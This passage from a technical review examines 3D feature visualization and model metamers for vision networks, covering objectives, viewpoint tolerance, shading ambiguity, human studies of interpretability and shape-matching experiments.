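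These shortcuts are hard to apply to feature visualization. A diffusion model can paint an object quickly because it has learned to make pictures from text. Normally no model has learned to make pictures for one particular channel, so the program still needs gradients from the network that contains the channel.

Style transfer is done both with and without optimizing each scene. *Optimization-Free Style Transfer for 3D Gaussian Splats* (Du Sablon and Hart, 2025) repaints scenes made of many small coloured blobs in under 2 minutes, without optimizing anything for the individual scene. In the paper's own comparison, however, a slower method that optimizes each scene preserved both content and style best.

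Kovács, Hermosilla and Raidou (2025), in *Style Brush*, still optimize one texture per object through rendered views. They credit the 2018 method with showing that a simple style loss on renderings gives textures about as good as flat images. Their system adds control over brush stroke direction and takes about 8 minutes per object. They chose optimization because single-pass methods can't yet create large patterns that are consistent from every side. Optimization gradually makes the placement of patterns consistent across views over many steps.

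Decatur, Liu and Dinh (2026) give a similar assessment in their teaching material, *Geometry Processing from 2D Image Priors*. They credit optimization with usually avoiding sharp boundaries between views, but note that it is slow and prone to the Janus effect, in which a front feature such as a face appears on several sides of an object. The Janus effect probably has much the same cause as the stars on the bunny: each view has to satisfy the objective by itself.

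## What an optimized texture shows about a network

*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* describes the aim of feature visualization as understanding "what neurons in a vision model are looking for". The article shows optimized textures but doesn't explain how one gets from a texture to a conclusion about the network. A reader who wants to draw such a conclusion needs an argument like this:

1. The optimized texture activates the feature strongly from many views.
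2. Whatever activates a feature strongly shows what the feature responds to.
3. Therefore, the texture shows what the feature responds to on a 3D surface.

This is a reconstruction. Mordvintsev and his co-authors make no such formal argument, and the artistic uses of their method don't depend on one.

### Weak views behind a high average

Averaging over views can favour a texture that fails from one side. Suppose one texture has activations of 12, 12, 12 and 0 in four equally likely views, and another has 8 in all four. The averages are 9 and 8, so the objective ranks the first texture higher.

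A different objective would reverse the ranking. If the program minimized the average of e⁻ᵃ, where a is the activation in a view, the first texture would score about 0.25 and the second about 0.0003. The program could still render one random view per step, because this objective is also an average over views. A view with an activation of 0 would have about 3,000 times the weight of one with an activation of 8, so the optimization would mostly improve the weak side.

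The adversarial turtle of 2017 already had some of this protection because its objective was an average log-probability, which falls steeply when the wrong class is very unlikely in even one view. For example, two views with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average probability as two views with 0.5 each, but they score worse because their average log-probability is −1.20 instead of −0.69.

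Researchers could also keep the 2018 objective and report the finished texture's mean and lowest activations over a few hundred new camera positions.

### Repeated patterns and whole objects

A texture can activate a channel from every side even if the network has no representation of the object. The network processes one rendering at a time and retains nothing from the previous one. If the channel responds to eyes, a bunny covered in eyes activates it from the front and from behind, but different eyes cause the activation in each view. Such a texture is evidence that the channel responds to eyes, but not that the network can recognize one eye, or one bunny, from several sides.

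Choosing a class output instead of a channel doesn't necessarily prevent the repetition. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) visualized class outputs of four image classifiers and judged the results by eye. Their flat images for MobileNet, a small convolutional network, contained clusters of ladybugs or butterflies, which they interpret as a strong reliance on local features. The clusters probably appear because MobileNet averages its last layer of features over all positions before it classifies the image, so a second ladybug raises the score further. Images for a vision transformer, which combines information from across the image, were more diffuse and had no clear boundaries.

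A researcher could test whether a feature tolerates a change of viewpoint by keeping one patch of the optimized texture, painting the rest of the object grey and rotating the object. When the patch is turned 60 degrees away from the camera, it appears half as wide. If the activation stays high, the feature tolerates that much distortion. If it drops sharply, the full texture probably activated the feature from all sides because some copy of the pattern always faced the camera.

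### Shape and shading

According to *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (Baker, Cutler and colleagues, 2026), humans recognize objects mainly by shape, whereas neural networks are more biased towards texture. A method that changes only the texture therefore concentrates on the kind of cue that networks are already biased towards and does not test how they respond to shape.

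The missing lighting creates an ambiguity as well. A dark band along the lower edge of a ball in the 2018 renderings can only be paint or part of the black background, whereas in a photograph it could be shadow. If a channel responds to the shading of rounded surfaces, the program can raise its activation by painting that shading onto the texture. A viewer then can't tell whether the channel responds to a dark colour or to the way light falls on a curve. Moving a light between optimization steps would help separate the two, because the painted shading would often conflict with the shading produced by the light.

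### Whether people learn anything from the images

Even if a texture activates a feature strongly from every side, people may misinterpret it. Beilharz and Wallis (2025), in *MRD*, cite three studies, two of them co-authored by Wallis, that cast doubt on how much people can learn from feature visualizations. All three are about flat images.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualizations*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) showed people reference images for a part of a network, then asked which of two new photographs activated it strongly. Participants were right 82 percent of the time when the references were optimized images, and 92 percent of the time when they were photographs from a collection that strongly activated the same part. Guessing would give 50 percent.

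That task favors photographs, because the new images were photographs too. Defenders of feature visualization can also reply that prediction was never its main benefit. Zhu and Cangelosi say that optimization separates what causes a response from what merely correlates with the cause.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this reply in *How Well Do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They covered a different square area in each of two copies of a photograph and asked participants which covering changed the activation more. To answer, participants had to know which part of the photograph caused the response. They were right about two thirds of the time with optimized images and 60 percent of the time with no reference images. Strongly activating photographs helped about as much as optimized images, so the experiment found no special benefit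 of optimized images for understanding what causes a response.

In *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built networks whose feature visualizations showed arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the networks handled photographs, a problem that better-trained viewers couldn't solve. Such networks are possible because optimized images differ enough from photographs for part of a network to detect the difference and switch to another response. They also found that ordinary, unmanipulated networks processed feature visualizations and natural images very differently.

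The manipulated networks show what can happen, but not how often it does. The result for ordinary networks matters more here. An optimized texture does activate the feature, but perhaps through paths in the network that photographs rarely use. An unlit bunny on a black background is also unlike an ordinary photograph, so there is no reason to expect 3D textures to be more reliable than flat images.

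The best remaining defence of optimized images is to treat them as hypotheses. Optimization can find patterns that are missing from a photo collection, and researchers can then test them. If a texture suggests that a channel responds to curved stripes, a researcher can render stripes with more and less curvature and measure the activation. The test works even if the researcher has misread the texture. Such tests are easy in a 3D scene because the researcher can change the pose or the light while keeping everything else fixed.

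### Untextured shapes for model neurons

Elumalai, Bashiri and colleagues (2025) ran tests of this kind in *Beyond Pixels*. They reversed the 2018 method by leaving the surface untextured and optimizing the shape. They optimized shapes for model neurons of area V4, a part of the monkey visual system whose neurons respond to curvature, material and 3D shape cues, among other things. A model neuron is a unit in a network that predicts how a real neuron responds to an image, so all the responses to the optimized shapes are predictions, not recordings from a monkey.

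The program starts with a flat sheet or a sphere under a fixed camera, with a point light near the camera and a grey background. It minimizes

L = −f(I) + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + λ₃L₃ + λ₄L₄

where f(I) is the predicted response to the rendering I. The four other terms keep the mesh regular. They penalize vertices that stray from the average position of their neighbours, unequal edge lengths, unequal triangle areas, and edges that turn away from their original direction. The weights λ come from a grid search.

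The program also moves vertices in groups. The displacement of a vertex at position v is

Δv = Σₖ δₖ exp(−‖v − cₖ‖² / 2σₖ²)

where cₖ is a control point on the surface, δₖ the distance and direction in which it pulls, and σₖ the width of its influence. A vertex at a distance of σₖ from the control point receives 61 percent of the pull, and one at twice that distance receives 14 percent. The surface therefore tends to bulge smoothly instead of breaking into spikes. The program learns both δₖ and σₖ.

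Elumalai and colleagues first tried the method on simulated cells whose best stimulus was known, a patch of blurred stripes. The optimized shapes reproduced the stripes when rendered, and the cells' responses approached the maximum of 1. One cell responded equally well wherever the light and dark bands fell, and different random starts put the bands in different positions. So, at least in simple cases, repeated runs can reveal which changes to a stimulus don't affect a cell's response.

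Elumalai and colleagues hand-picked V4 neurons whose optimized flat images looked geometric, so the results may not be typical of the area. The 3D shapes resembled the flat images but produced lower predicted responses. The researchers attribute this to missing texture, since V4 neurons are thought to encode texture as well as shape.

This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. Unlike the flat images, the shapes were also subject to mesh penalties and had to appear as one lit surface, and either constraint could lower the response to them. Adding an optimized texture to the same shapes would show how much of the gap it closes.

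The researchers examined one neuron, Unit 521, in more detail. After optimizing an object's shape for a single view, they rotated the object around two axes and recorded the neuron's predicted response at each angle. The response persisted through moderate rotations. This is better evidence of tolerance to viewpoint than a high average over views would be, because the program had not optimized the object for the other angles.

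Then they returned the object to a fixed pose and moved the light across a half-dome in front of it. The unit responded most strongly when the light was near the front, shifted towards the upper right. The object's curve was visible under almost every light, but the unit responded strongly only to some patterns of shading, so a curved outline alone was not enough. With an unlit texture, they could not have separated the effect of the curve from that of the light.

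### Matching activations instead of maximizing them

Beilharz and Wallis changed the objective as well as the scene. Instead of making one activation as high as possible, they looked for a scene that differs physically from a target scene but gives a network nearly the same activations. Vision scientists call such a pair metamers, and when the observer is a network, the term is model metamers. If h(x) is the list of activations for an image x, and x* is an image of the target, the two problems are

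maximize a(x)

minimize D(h(x), h(x*))

where D measures the difference between two lists.

Optimizing an object to match a feature's activation on a target can reveal changes that leave the activation the same. Suppose a feature responds to redness and ignores shape. Maximizing its activation makes the object as red as possible but leaves the starting shape unchanged, so a viewer might think the feature responds to that shape too. If the object instead has to match the activation of a pale red target, any shape with the same redness works. If runs from several starting shapes all match the target but still look different, the feature probably ignores those differences.

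Beilharz and Wallis used a renderer that simulates light paths, and optimized either an object's material or its shape. The material runs adjusted an object on a checkerboard to match one of four materials in four views. The shape runs deformed a sphere with 16,000 vertices to match a dog, a dragon, a lion statue or a monkey's head under one of three lighting conditions. The shape runs used 25 views, except for the monkey's head, which had 8.

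They compared activations using the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The cosine ignores overall strength, so a scene that activates every neuron half as much as the target still scores 1. For each scene and network, they reconstructed the target from its pixels in a separate run and used the similarity that run reached as the threshold. A run counted as a metamer if its similarity was at least that high.

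The six models were ResNet-50 and VGG, two convolutional image classifiers; ResNet-50-SIN, trained on images with altered textures so that it relies more on shape; LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity built on VGG and tuned to human judgements; and the vision transformers CLIP and DINOv2.

| Model | Material metamers (of 4) | Shape metamers (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | 3 | 7 |
| LPIPS | 3 | 7 |
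| DINOv2 | 3 | 0 |
| ResNet-50-SIN | 3 | 0 |
| CLIP | 2 | 0 |
| ResNet-50 | 0 | 1 |

Of the 24 material runs, 14 succeeded, as did 15 of the 72 shape runs. (The paper's text reports 56 shape failures, but its results list 57.) All six translucent runs failed. Many failures were narrow. For example, ResNet-50 missed the threshold for the other three materials by 0.003 or less.

VGG and LPIPS account for 14 of the 15 shape metamers, probably in part because Beilharz and Wallis matched several layers of these models but only the second-to-last layer of the two ResNets. Early layers retain much of an image's detail, so matching them pushes the rendering towards the target itself. The table is therefore not a fair ranking of how well the models represent shape.

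ResNet-50-SIN was expected to recover shapes better than ResNet-50 because of its training. It produced no shape metamers, but its similarity scores hardly vary. In one run with the dog, the score peaked at 0.998 in the first of up to 500 rounds, just below the threshold of 0.999. When the score starts so close to its maximum, the optimization has little room to improve it.

For ResNet-50 and the dragon, the optimization produced a spiky blob that no person would call a dragon, yet its similarity to the target was 0.972. Beilharz and Wallis conclude that ResNet-50 treats a very wide range of shapes as equivalent.

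The blob is not a metamer by their own definition, however, because it scored below the threshold of 0.994. The run that worked from pixels reached that value with a faithful dragon, so the optimization that produced the blob missed a better match. The blob shows that a shape can score high without resembling the target, but not that ResNet-50 can't distinguish the two.

The threshold can also be too lenient. VGG's dragon under one lighting counts as a metamer with a similarity of only 0.578, because the pixel run had reached 0.519. As a control, Beilharz and Wallis compared the targets with 1,000 random objects. Averaged over all the shape experiments, the random objects scored clearly lower than the optimized shapes, so the optimization found more than an arbitrary object.

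Three explanations have been suggested for why materials were easier to match than shapes. A material has fewer degrees of freedom than a shape. Changing it also affects the whole image smoothly, while moving a vertex can abruptly change what is visible. Finally, networks may encode texture and shading more explicitly than geometry. The first two could explain the difference without the third, so the result is only weak evidence of a texture bias.

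Beilharz and Wallis also speculate that a person who could take part in such an experiment would produce a family of different dragons, all recognizable to other people. Their results could mean, they write, that no network yet has such a humanlike representation. Six models are too few for that conclusion, and Beilharz and Wallis name other possible causes of the poor shapes. Some cameras viewed the objects from below, an angle rare in the networks' training photographs, and the networks may generally handle renderings differently from photographs.

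A matching objective would also work with the 2018 method. The program could start from several random textures on the same bunny and optimize each to match the activations of a chosen texture.
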